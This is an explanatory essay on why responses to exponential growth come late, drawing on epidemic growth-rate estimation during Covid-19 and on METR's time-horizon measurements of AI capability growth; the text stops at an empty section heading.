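# Why societies respond late to fast-growing AI capabilities

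## Exponential growth and the parts of a late response

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal span of time. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, as do yeast cells that split every ten minutes and infections in the first weeks of an epidemic. Some researchers think that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown this way since about 2019. Such growth is hard to respond to in time because the quantity stays small for most of its history, so people notice it late. Their response then takes time to work, while the growth continues.

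It is odd that this should catch anyone out. Nobody can plot next year's earthquakes, but anyone with a pencil can plot a doubling. Even so, people who look at the same early figures disagree about whether anything important is happening. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the writer recalls that after the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 most people were dismissive of language models, while to him a flood was plainly on its way. (That is the memory of someone who took the alarmed side.)

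Societies respond late partly for psychological reasons, but a good deal of the delay comes from the shape of the exponential curve. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book built around a computer model of the world economy, illustrates this with a French children's riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29, with one day left. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, use an Olympic swimming pool instead. If it starts with one drop of water and the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows after six minutes. At five minutes it is about 1.5% full, so someone who looked then would see a nearly empty pool and have one minute to stop the water.

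### Growth rate, doubling time and ceiling

The growth rate r is the fraction by which a quantity grows per unit of time, and the doubling time T is the time it takes to double. For steady exponential growth from a starting size x₀:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where T = ln 2 / r

Dividing 70 by the growth rate in per cent gives the approximate doubling time, because ln 2 is about 0.69. For example, money at 7% annual interest doubles in about ten years. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

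"Exponential" describes the shape of growth, not its speed. According to *The Limits to Growth*, world population was growing at about 0.3% a year in 1650, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. By 1970 the rate had risen to 2.1% and the doubling time had dropped to 33 years. Because the growth rate can change, a projection that assumes a fixed doubling time T is accurate only as long as the actual doubling time stays close to T.

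No exponential goes on for ever. King and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player picks two friends whom nobody has picked yet: the numbers double for a few rounds, and then the players run out of people. The standard description of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shape that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

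The term in brackets slows growth as the quantity approaches its ceiling. Early on, this effect is too weak to see. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it still grows at 90%. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half, and the amount added each month, which had been rising until then, begins to shrink.

### Capability, access and use

People who argue about whether AI is "growing exponentially" often mix up three quantities. Capability is what the best existing AI system can do. Access is who can get hold of a system with that capability, whether by paying for it, downloading it or working at the company that built it. Use is how much people and firms do with it.

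Capability, access and use can grow at different speeds and level off at different heights. For example, a model that only its developer's staff can run adds to capability but hardly to access, while a tool that comes with every office computer but that few workers open has wide access and little use. Use, measured as a share of firms, cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. The length of task that an AI system can complete has no such obvious limit. One person can therefore be right that capability is rising steeply, and another that most firms have barely changed how they work.

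Which of the three matters depends on the harm. Job losses follow adoption. A cyberattack by a single criminal group requires access but not wide adoption, and an accident inside a laboratory can happen as soon as the capability exists. A government that watches only adoption figures would therefore get late warning of the cyberattack and might get none before the accident.

### From first sign to effect

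In the thirty-year update of *Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004) name three conditions that together produce an overshoot, all of them necessary: rapid change, a limit beyond which the system cannot safely go, and a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit and responding to it. The growth and the limit may be hard to change, which leaves the delay as the condition to work on.

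The response lag is the whole time from the first usable sign of a problem to the moment a response takes effect. It runs through five steps:

1. A sign appears, and it appears late when the early effects are tiny, scattered or out of sight.
2. Someone measures it, which takes long when nobody collects the relevant figures as a matter of routine.
3. People believe the measurement, which takes long when the data are noisy or when earlier alarms came to nothing.
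4. Someone decides, which takes long when many parties must agree and some of them would bear most of the cost.
5. The action takes effect, which takes long when it depends on new staff or equipment, or when the harm already in the system has yet to work its way through.

Strictly, the lag begins at the first step. A late sign means the problem is larger by then, but it does not lengthen the lag.

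The history of PCBs, oily chemicals used mainly to cool electrical equipment, shows how unevenly a delay can be divided among the parts of a response. Industry began making PCBs in 1929. In 1966 the Danish researcher Søren Jensen was looking for the pesticide DDT when he found that PCBs had also spread through the environment, so the problem had gone without a usable measurement for 37 years. Many countries banned PCBs from the 1970s on, but Meadows and colleagues report a 1989 estimate that 30% of all the PCBs ever made had already escaped and much of the rest was in old equipment. They also give a Dutch example with an even longer delay after the ban. The Netherlands banned a soil disinfectant in 1990, and a 1991 calculation predicted that its contaminant would peak in the groundwater in 2020.

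Delays can cause people to overshoot a target even when politics plays no part. *The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) describes a simulator in which high-school students aimed for a stated level of blood alcohol. Alcohol passes slowly from the stomach into the body, and the students could not observe how much was still in the stomach. On average, they overshot their target by 86%. The task involved no exponential growth, and each student made decisions for only one simulated drinker. Epidemic planners face both delays and politics. *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A* attributes late controls to the difficulty of recognising an outbreak in its early stages and to logistical, political and economic constraints.

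For AI, the first step is itself in dispute. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, accepts that his relatively calm view assumes a clear warning before it is too late. If no warning came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough. On this view, getting an early sign depends partly on people looking for it.

### What a lag costs

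If growth continues at a constant doubling time while the response is on its way, then:

size when the response takes effect = size when noticed × 2^(response lag / doubling time)

Epidemiologists use the same relation in another form. If each infected person infects R others, an intervention that comes one generation of infections later faces an outbreak about R times as large (*Mechanics of pandemics*), and one that comes k generations later faces an outbreak about R^k times as large. In the European Covid-19 outbreaks of March 2020, cases doubled about every three days and measures took at least nine days to show in the data. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) equate that delay with eightfold growth.

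A quantity that starts at 0.1% of its ceiling and doubles every four months needs about ten doublings, or 40 months, to reach it. The ceiling here is only a reference point and doesn't slow the growth. This doubling time is close to the 131 days that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites for the length of tasks AI models have managed since 2023. After 20 months, the quantity is at only 3.2% of the ceiling. It passes 12.5% around month 28, and the remaining seven-eighths of the growth happens in the last year.

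Suppose people notice the quantity in month 23, when it reaches 5%. With a lag of 12 months, it doubles three times and reaches 40% before the response takes effect. If the lag is 18 months, the quantity passes the ceiling first, and the response comes too late to prevent this.

| Noticed at | After a 6-month lag | After 12 months | After 18 months | Longest lag that still stays below the ceiling |
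|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 23% | 26.6 months |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | past the ceiling | 17.3 months |
| 10% | 28% | 80% | past the ceiling | 13.3 months |

How much the quantity grows during the lag depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. If the doubling time were eight months, the 18-month lag would end at 24% and nobody would call it a failure. Noticing the quantity at half the size gains exactly one doubling time, which is four months in the example. Doubling the ceiling gains only the same four months, though building that capacity may take an enormous effort.

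The lengths of the steps in the lag add up in the exponent, so each month of delay multiplies the final size by about 1.19, whether it is spent collecting data or drafting a law. An agency that shortens its own procedure by two months gains nothing if the argument over the evidence then takes two months longer.

At 5%, with a year's lag ahead, decision-makers need a response that can cope with 40%, eight times what they can see. King and colleagues point out that in an epidemic, early action can mean imposing drastic measures on a whole population while cases are still few, which is hard to defend socially and politically. If the measures work, the large number of cases they were meant to prevent never appears.

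### If the curve bends early

The formula assumes that growth does not slow down. If the same quantity follows a logistic curve with the same starting pace and ceiling, it rises more slowly. From 5%, when it is noticed, it reaches about 30% after 12 months, compared with 40% under exponential growth. After 18 months it reaches 54%, whereas exponential growth would have taken it past the mark. The late response is still much worse than the prompt one, but it has some value.

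An earlier slowdown makes a far bigger difference. Suppose growth levels off at a tenth of the level people feared. By the time they notice it at 5% of the feared level, it is already halfway to its true ceiling and slowing. It reaches 8.9% after 12 months and 9.6% after 18 months, so waiting the extra half year changes the outcome very little, and an expensive emergency programme would have achieved little. The case for patience is strongest here, but it depends on where the ceiling is, which is what early data reveal least about.

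A late response may also have mild consequences because the damage heals. Most overshoots do little harm, as Meadows and colleagues concede, and people learn to avoid or soften the familiar ones. In their account, a system that recovers quickly after an overload swings above and below its limit for a while and then settles. A system that suffers permanent damage can collapse, because the overload lowers the limit. For example, when cattle strip a pasture to the roots, the soil blows away and the land feeds fewer cattle than before. The harm from a late response therefore depends on both how far growth has gone by the end of the lag and how much of the damage people can undo.

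While a curve is still steep, it is hard to tell whether it is about to bend. A logistic curve has only three free parameters, so three perfect measurements would determine it, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that a little noise in the data leaves the turning point and the ceiling very uncertain.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the length of task that each of 15 leading models could complete half the time in tests by the evaluation organisation METR. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. METR had fitted an exponential to similar data and found no sign of an inflection. METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the lengths themselves, so the few newest models with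 the longest tasks largely determine the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

More interestingly, they suggest that a long exponential may consist of several S-curves in succession. They treat a model's ability as the product of the underlying language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. As the first curve flattens, the second is still steep, and the product keeps rising until the last curve has bent. On this view there is always a ceiling, but a new technique can raise it, so an observer who correctly sees one component levelling off may still be wrong about overall ability.

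Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to this kind of forecast, reports that the next model released after the analysis did not follow the flattening curve. It compares this to the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which year after year forecast that additions of solar power would level off while they kept growing. The reply accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they are writing. However, its examples are all failed forecasts, and a fair count would also include the plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly.

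## Estimating a growth rate from early data

Epidemiologists often have to estimate a growth rate from a week or two of poor data, while the outbreak is still growing. Their basic method is simple. If cases follow x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt), taking logarithms gives

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + r · t

which is a straight line with slope r. An analyst takes the logarithm of each day's count, fits a line by least squares and reads off the slope. A slope of 0.231 a day, for example, means that cases double every 3 days.

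Taking logarithms also changes how much each day matters. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted Spain's first Covid-19 wave on a logarithmic scale because a linear one would give later days too much weight. (METR and Ge and colleagues differed over the same choice when they fitted AI task lengths.)

### The price of certainty

Real counts scatter around the line. Let σ be the typical size of this scatter on the logarithmic scale. With σ = 0.3, a typical day's count is about a third above the line or a quarter below it. Chance alone produces this much scatter when there are about 11 cases a day. At higher counts, scatter this large has other causes too, such as laboratories closing at weekends.

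If the errors on different days are independent, the standard error of the slope from n consecutive daily counts is

SE(r) = σ · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

A longer record adds data points and also lengthens the fitted line, so an error at either end tilts the line less. Doubling the number of days therefore cuts the error in the estimated growth rate by a factor of about 2.8, compared with only 1.4 for doubling the number of measurements of a fixed quantity.

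Here is what the formula gives for σ = 0.3 and a true doubling time of 3 days:

| Days of data | 95% range for the doubling time | Daily cases compared with day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 to 5.8 days | – |
| 10 | 2.3 to 4.2 days | 2 times |
| 14 | 2.6 to 3.6 days | 5 times |
| 21 | 2.7 to 3.3 days | 25 times |

The second week of data greatly narrows the range of plausible growth rates, but daily cases grow fivefold during that week. They grow fivefold again during the third week, whose data narrows the range only a little further.

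Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the analyst knows σ. If the analyst has to estimate σ from the same seven points, the range becomes 1.8 to 8.1 days. Errors on neighbouring days also tend to be correlated, for example when a laboratory works through a backlog, which widens the range further.

Uncertainty about the growth rate leads to much larger uncertainty about the number of cases. At the fast end of the range estimated from the first week, daily cases rise about 120-fold over the following two weeks, compared with about fivefold at the slow end. Still, seven days of data are enough to rule out a doubling time of ten days. If a health ministry would take the same measures at a doubling time of 5.8 days as at 2, a second week of data would not change its decision.

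### Europe in March 2020

In early 2020, published estimates of the Covid-19 doubling time differed by a factor of two or more. Most early papers gave figures of 5 to 7 days, which came mostly from China. Pellis and colleagues estimated about 3 days for Europe, using two methods. For the five worst-affected countries, they fitted a smooth curve that allowed the growth rate to change from day to day and corrected for the day of the week. For every European country with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March, they fitted a straight line to the logged counts over nine days, starting when the country's running total reached 20. The result depends heavily on which days are included, so they used the same rule for every country except Denmark and Romania, where they adjusted it slightly.

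The national doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average just under 3. With nine data points and σ = 0.3, chance would spread the estimates from about 2.3 to 4.5 days if every country had the same true rate. The differences between countries may therefore be mostly chance, but the average is much more reliable than any single estimate.

A rapid increase in testing can raise the number of confirmed cases and look like fast growth in infections, so Pellis and colleagues also looked at Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions. These doubled every two to three days. More testing would have had little effect on intensive-care admissions, so this is good evidence that the fast growth was real.

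Their other main figure, the delay of at least nine days before an intervention showed in the data, came from patient records. From 13 March, the UK tested people with symptoms only if they went into hospital. On average, people developed symptoms about five days after infection and entered hospital about five days after that, so the newest confirmed cases reflected infections from well over a week earlier. The two stages took a little over nine days in Hong Kong, and only Singapore was faster.

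National case curves were consistent with this. On 13 March the UK asked people with symptoms to isolate, but confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for another nine days, increasing roughly eightfold. Italian cases followed a similar pattern after schools closed on 5 March. The patient records are stronger evidence than these curves, which would be weak evidence on their own because a mild measure may have done little and governments added stronger ones within days.

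On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues presented the 3-day figure to a modelling group that advised the British government. Until then, the government's scientific advisers had agreed on a doubling time of 5 to 6 days. If cases double every 5.5 days, they grow about threefold during the nine-day delay and sixfold in two weeks, compared with 25-fold in two weeks if they double every 3 days. A team at Public Health England had independently found a doubling time of 3 days, and the advisers quickly revised their estimate.

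Publication took far longer. A prominent journal took a month to reject the paper as insufficiently novel, invited a new version after an appeal, and then rejected that version partly because it was out of date. A year later, the longer doubling times still dominated the cited literature. Pellis and colleagues attribute this partly to a race to publish first, in which early estimates in well-known journals attract attention and later papers repeat them.

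### Growth rate or reproduction number

Most public discussion of the pandemic used a different number, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Its value in a population with no immunity and no control measures is the basic reproduction number, R₀. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. To stop it, a country must prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R of transmission, which is half when R is 2 and three-quarters when R is 4.

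R contains no information about time. If each infected person infects two others, infections double with every generation, whether a generation takes three days or twenty years. The missing piece is the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derived the exact relation:

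1/R = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ra) · g(a) da

Here g(a) is the distribution of generation intervals. The people who infect others today caught the disease at various times in the past. In an epidemic growing at rate r, the number who caught it a days ago is e^(−ra) times today's number of new infections. Each of them causes new infections today at the rate R · g(a). The sum of these infections over all a must equal today's number of new infections, and dividing both sides by that number and by R gives the equation above.

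Two special cases are common in practice. If all generation intervals have the same length T, the equation becomes R = e^(rT). If their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean T, as in the simplest epidemic model, it becomes R = 1 + rT. The online mathematics magazine Plus gives a formula that covers both, R = (1 + rκT)^(1/κ), where κ measures how much the intervals vary. The exponential case has κ = 1, and the formula approaches the equal-interval case as κ approaches zero.

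For a given growth rate and mean interval, R is highest when all intervals are equal. When they vary, the people who infect others early more than make up for those who do so late, so a lower R produces the same growth.

How much the choice of formula matters depends on the disease. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, Wallinga and Lipsitch used a growth rate of about 0.20 a day and a mean interval of 2.85 days from a Japanese household study. The formulas gave values of R between 1.57 and 1.77. For hepatitis C, with growth of about 10% a year and a mean interval of about 20 years, the textbook formula gives an R of 2.9 and the formula for equal intervals gives 6.8.

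For Covid-19 in March 2020, a growth rate of 0.25 a day was also compatible with a wide range of R₀ values, from 2 to 5, according to Pellis and colleagues. The main reason was that nobody knew how much transmission happened before symptoms. Inferring the growth rate from R₀ was just as unreliable. An influential early paper obtained an R₀ of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days and long generation intervals borrowed from SARS, a related disease. With shorter intervals, the same R₀ fits an epidemic that grows more than twice as fast, so a minister who knew only R₀ could not tell how soon the hospitals would fill.

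Pellis and colleagues prefer the growth rate for deciding when to act. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains that the growth rate can be estimated from case counts alone, while estimating the reproduction number, R, also requires an assumed generation interval. The growth rate is also needed to calculate how much cases grow during a response lag.

Unlike the growth rate, R helps show how much transmission a country must prevent, but it is a poor guide to how hard that will be. Pellis and colleagues compare two imaginary diseases. One has an R₀ of 4 but spreads only after symptoms begin, so isolating the sick can stop it. The other has an R₀ of 2 but spreads mostly before symptoms, so stopping it may require quarantining people who appear healthy.

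### When the counts are wrong

Health agencies never count every infection, but undercounting doesn't by itself distort the estimated growth rate. If a country detects one infection in ten throughout, the logarithm of every count is lower by the same amount, ln 10, so the slope of the logarithms over time doesn't change. People can therefore disagree widely about the true number of infections and still agree on the doubling time.

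The slope gives the wrong growth rate when the share of infections detected changes over time. If infections grow at rate r and the detected share falls at rate d, confirmed cases grow at rate r − d. Suppose infections double every 3 days while the detected share halves every week because testing cannot keep up. Confirmed cases then double every 5.25 days. At the extreme, a laboratory that can confirm at most 500 cases a day will report 500 a day once it reaches that limit, no matter how fast the epidemic grows.

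Expanding testing causes the opposite error, making growth look too fast. If the detected share of cases doubles every week, the same epidemic appears to double every 2.1 days. This exaggeration cannot last, because the share cannot exceed 100%. A country that starts by detecting one case in ten can double that share only a little over three times, whereas a falling share can keep halving indefinitely. Pellis and colleagues argue that, unless community testing is increasing, analysts are more likely to underestimate growth than to overestimate it consistently.

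Reporting delays distort the newest figures most. Many agencies list cases by the date symptoms began, so counts for recent dates are incomplete until the remaining reports arrive. For example, an agency might have seven days of data on an epidemic that doubles every 3 days, with all reports received for the first four days but only 80%, 50% and 20% for the last three. A line fitted to the logarithms of the seven daily counts would be almost exactly flat, and an analyst who did not correct for the missing reports would conclude that the epidemic had stopped growing.

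One remedy is to drop the incomplete days, but in this example that leaves four points, which are too few to rule out zero growth when σ = 0.3. The other is to scale up the recent counts according to how late reports usually arrive. This works as long as the delays have not changed, but an outbreak that overwhelms the laboratories is likely to change them.

The delays between stages of illness are also hard to measure. During fast growth most infections are recent, so people who progress slowly from one stage to the next have often not reached the later stage when the analyst looks. A simple average therefore underestimates the delay. Pellis and colleagues corrected their own estimates for this and found that none of the published estimates they compared were fully corrected.

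### A fast component in a falling total

Even perfect counts can mislead when they combine groups with different growth rates. Suppose a country has 1,000 daily cases of an old strain, halving every two weeks, and 10 of a new strain, doubling every week.

| Week | Old strain | New strain | Total | Share of new strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 40 | 540 | 7% |
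| 4 | 250 | 160 | 410 | 39% |
| 6 | 125 | 640 | 765 | 84% |
| 8 | 63 | 2,560 | 2,623 | 98% |

The total falls for almost four weeks. A line fitted to its logarithm over the first two weeks slopes clearly downward, and a government that relied on it might well lift restrictions. By the time the total starts to rise, the new strain has grown more than thirteenfold. After six and a half weeks the total is back where it started, but nine in ten cases are now of the new strain, which doubles every week.

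Someone who sorted the cases by strain would see the danger much earlier. The ratio of new-strain to old-strain cases doubles every 4.7 days from the beginning, so its logarithm rises in a straight line even while the total is still falling. This method requires a test that can tell the strains apart and a large enough sample, because a random hundred cases at week 0 would include only one case of the new strain on average.

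The Alpha variant of the Covid-19 virus emerged in the UK while other strains were already causing many infections. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (Parag and Donnelly, 2022) gives this as an example of how existing cases can mask a new strain. By the spring of 2021, Alpha was itself shrinking while the Delta variant grew. Dagpunar, in a contribution to a Royal Statistical Society discussion, estimated R for each variant on 15 May 2021. With a mean generation interval of 5.2 days, the estimates were 0.75 for Alpha, 1.37 for Delta and 1.12 for the two together.

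These figures imply that Delta already made up about 60% of the weighted total. With the same two values of R, the combined R would have stayed below 1 until Delta's share reached 40%. Anyone watching only the combined R would therefore have thought the epidemic was shrinking for most of Delta's rise. Delta's R ranges from 1.17 to 1.51 under other assumptions about the generation interval, but in every case Alpha was shrinking and Delta was growing.

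Combining data across places or age groups can also hide early growth. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* examines six sets of Covid-19 data, from Norwegian districts to regions of New York state, in which resurgences started locally before they spread. But splitting the data into small groups makes the counts noisier. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* finds that the usual average hides early signs of resurgence, while a popular alternative amplifies random variation and gives false signs of instability.

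### Why a resurgence is detected late

Parag and Donnelly asked how quickly anyone could notice that R had risen above 1 after a quiet period, even if every case were reported immediately. In their model, the number of new cases each day varies randomly around R times the current infectiousness, which is the sum of recent cases weighted by how infectious each still is. The standard error of R is at best about √(R/λ), where λ is that infectiousness added up over the days used for the estimate.

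When R is near 1, the standard error is about 0.2 for λ = 25 and 0.05 for λ = 400. A rise from 1 to 1.2 is about four standard errors at λ = 400 but only one at λ = 25, where it is easy to mistake for chance. Resurgences usually begin when there are few cases, but governments tend to impose controls when there are many, so they soon have enough data to see whether the controls work.

Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases. They compared an estimate that used only the data available on each day with one that also used all later data, and measured how far the first lagged behind the second. The lag was at least five to ten times as long for a resurgence as for a successful suppression.

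The longer lag was only about one generation interval, which is a matter of days for Covid-19, so the ratio is less alarming than it sounds. Cases multiply by roughly R in that time, so if R is modest, this delay alone allows little growth. However, it adds to reporting delays, and it lengthens when a resurgence begins in one group while cases in others are stable or falling.

Better statistical methods cannot remove this limit, because the information is not yet in the case counts. Parag and Donnelly recommend collecting new kinds of data, such as measurements of virus in wastewater, and acting earlier despite the risk of false alarms. They did not model the harm a false alarm would do, and they acknowledge that a full comparison of harms could make some delay acceptable.

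### Forecasting the turning point

A government also wants to know when growth will end. Castro and colleagues studied this with an epidemic model in which people move into and out of confinement. If confinement is strict enough, infections peak and decline. If it is slightly too weak, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not prove that the epidemic is under control.

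The model was fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the national lockdown began. It matched past cases well but gave only a 26% probability that confinement would bring a peak. In the other 74% of cases, the epidemic kept growing, but more slowly. The actual peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not show that the forecast was wrong.

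Poor data were only part of the difficulty. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors, the forecasts still varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Small differences in the estimated rates produce differences in the forecasts that grow exponentially along with the epidemic.

Their model can represent growth that slows without stopping. Fitting a logistic curve assumes that growth has a ceiling, so the data can only help estimate where that ceiling is.

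Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, examined whether data can do even that. They conclude that accurate long-term predictions are possible only after new infections have peaked, which on a logistic curve of total infections happens halfway to the ceiling. Part of their analysis uses three equally spaced totals, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the quantity

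y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂

For a pure exponential, this number is zero because each total is the same multiple of the one before. It is positive when growth is slowing, so the only evidence for a ceiling in three such points is how far the number is above zero.

Suppose the true ceiling is one million infections and a logistic curve passes through totals of 625, 2,494 and 9,901. Pure exponential growth from the same start would reach about 9,990 at the third reading, less than 1% more. If the third count is 1% too low, the curve through the three points has a ceiling of about 356,000. If it is 1% too high, the three points imply no ceiling, because the totals then seem to grow slightly faster than an exponential.

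If the readings are taken later on the same curve, at 58,824, 200,000 and 500,000 infections, the same 1% error in the last count changes the estimated ceiling by less than 4%. But half of the infections have already happened by the time of the last reading.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for S-shaped curves in general, including those that describe the spread of technologies. These curves often fit past data very well, but they tend to forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

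Turning points take time to recognise even after they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that its method could detect turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. One of these turning points marked the start of a second wave.

Information other than case counts can sometimes help forecasters predict a turning point. For the Zika outbreak in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and local mosquito numbers fall to a low level from May each year. Forecasters therefore had a reason to expect the turning point before May 2016, which they could not have learned from the early case counts.

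## Measuring how fast AI capabilities grow

Estimating a doubling time for AI capability requires a quantity that can keep doubling. Epidemiologists can count infected people, but AI capability has no such natural unit. Nobody can say what "twice as good at mathematics" means, and because test scores can't exceed 100%, the scores of improving models eventually flatten out on any fixed exam.

### The time horizon

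Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human working time as the unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes over it, that the model completes half the time. Their organisation, METR, estimates it in five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to more than 20 hours of work, and a program can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded.
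2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is, so h is the time horizon.
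5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, much as an epidemiologist does with case counts. The slope gives the doubling time.

The method for estimating the horizons does not use release dates. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential trend is therefore an observation, not an assumption of the method.

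In a note on limitations from METR (2026), one of the lead authors complains that many people overstate the precision of the time horizon and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. A model with a 12-hour horizon usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so the figure does not mean that it works alone for 12 hours. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, like a new contractor, and an employee who already knew the project would need less time.

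A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average over tasks that it completes with different reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Which doubling time

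Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they noted that growth might have quickened in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time depends strongly on where the series begins:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
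|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth looks faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks enlarged the acceleration but did not create it. Under Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the recent trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for its three earliest models.

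Short periods also contain few models. The 95% range for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR published no range for the 89-day figure.

Nguyen and Fithian found another possible cause when they re-analysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

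The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the acceleration in those years may be an artefact of the tasks. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, which was all above it. The horizon rose from one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for its Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 100 days.

The choice of window matters a great deal when planning a response. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours at the start of a one-year response lag. By the end of the year, it would be about 43 hours (one working week) on the trend since 2019, but about 210 hours (more than five working weeks) on the trend since 2024.

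### Why steady growth looks sudden on a test

Most AI tests report the share of tasks that a model passes. If every task on a test takes a person 16 hours, and we set β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with a horizon of h hours passes a share 1/(1 + 16/h) of the tasks. The table also shows the share under two other assumptions about how success falls with task length.

| Time horizon | Simplified curve (β = 1) | Shallower curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
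|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5% | 8% | practically 0% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 16% | 0.002% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 70% | 84% |

The shallower curve is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, which reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of a little over an hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) is based on the idea of a constant failure rate. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in each part of a task that would take a human one minute, its chance of success halves with every additional h hours of task length.

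Each row of the table is two doublings after the one above it, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. On a test with 20 such tasks, under the simplified curve, the model with a 15-minute horizon has about a three-in-four chance of passing none. Eight months later, its successor passes one on average. Two years after that, the latest model passes 16. Someone who followed only this score would see almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise, although the horizon grew at the same rate throughout.

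In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, its test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September, a newer model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models on equal terms.

Steady growth alone would not produce such a jump, at least on the simplified curve. Rising from 0.5% to 62.7% takes more than eight doublings of the horizon, but six months at a doubling time of four months allows only one and a half, enough to reach about 1.4%. The comparison is loose because the puzzles vary in length. Still, either success on them rises much more steeply with ability than the simplified curve assumes, or models improved unusually fast at this kind of puzzle, and the March score did not indicate which to expect.

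The opposite problem appears near the top of the scale, where a model whose horizon grows from 64 hours to 256 improves its score only from 80% to 94% on the simplified curve. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models pass nearly everything on it, because it then reveals little about further growth. METR delays saturation by using tasks of many lengths, so that some are neither trivial nor hopeless for any given model, but it needs ever longer tasks as models improve.

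### Where the tasks run out

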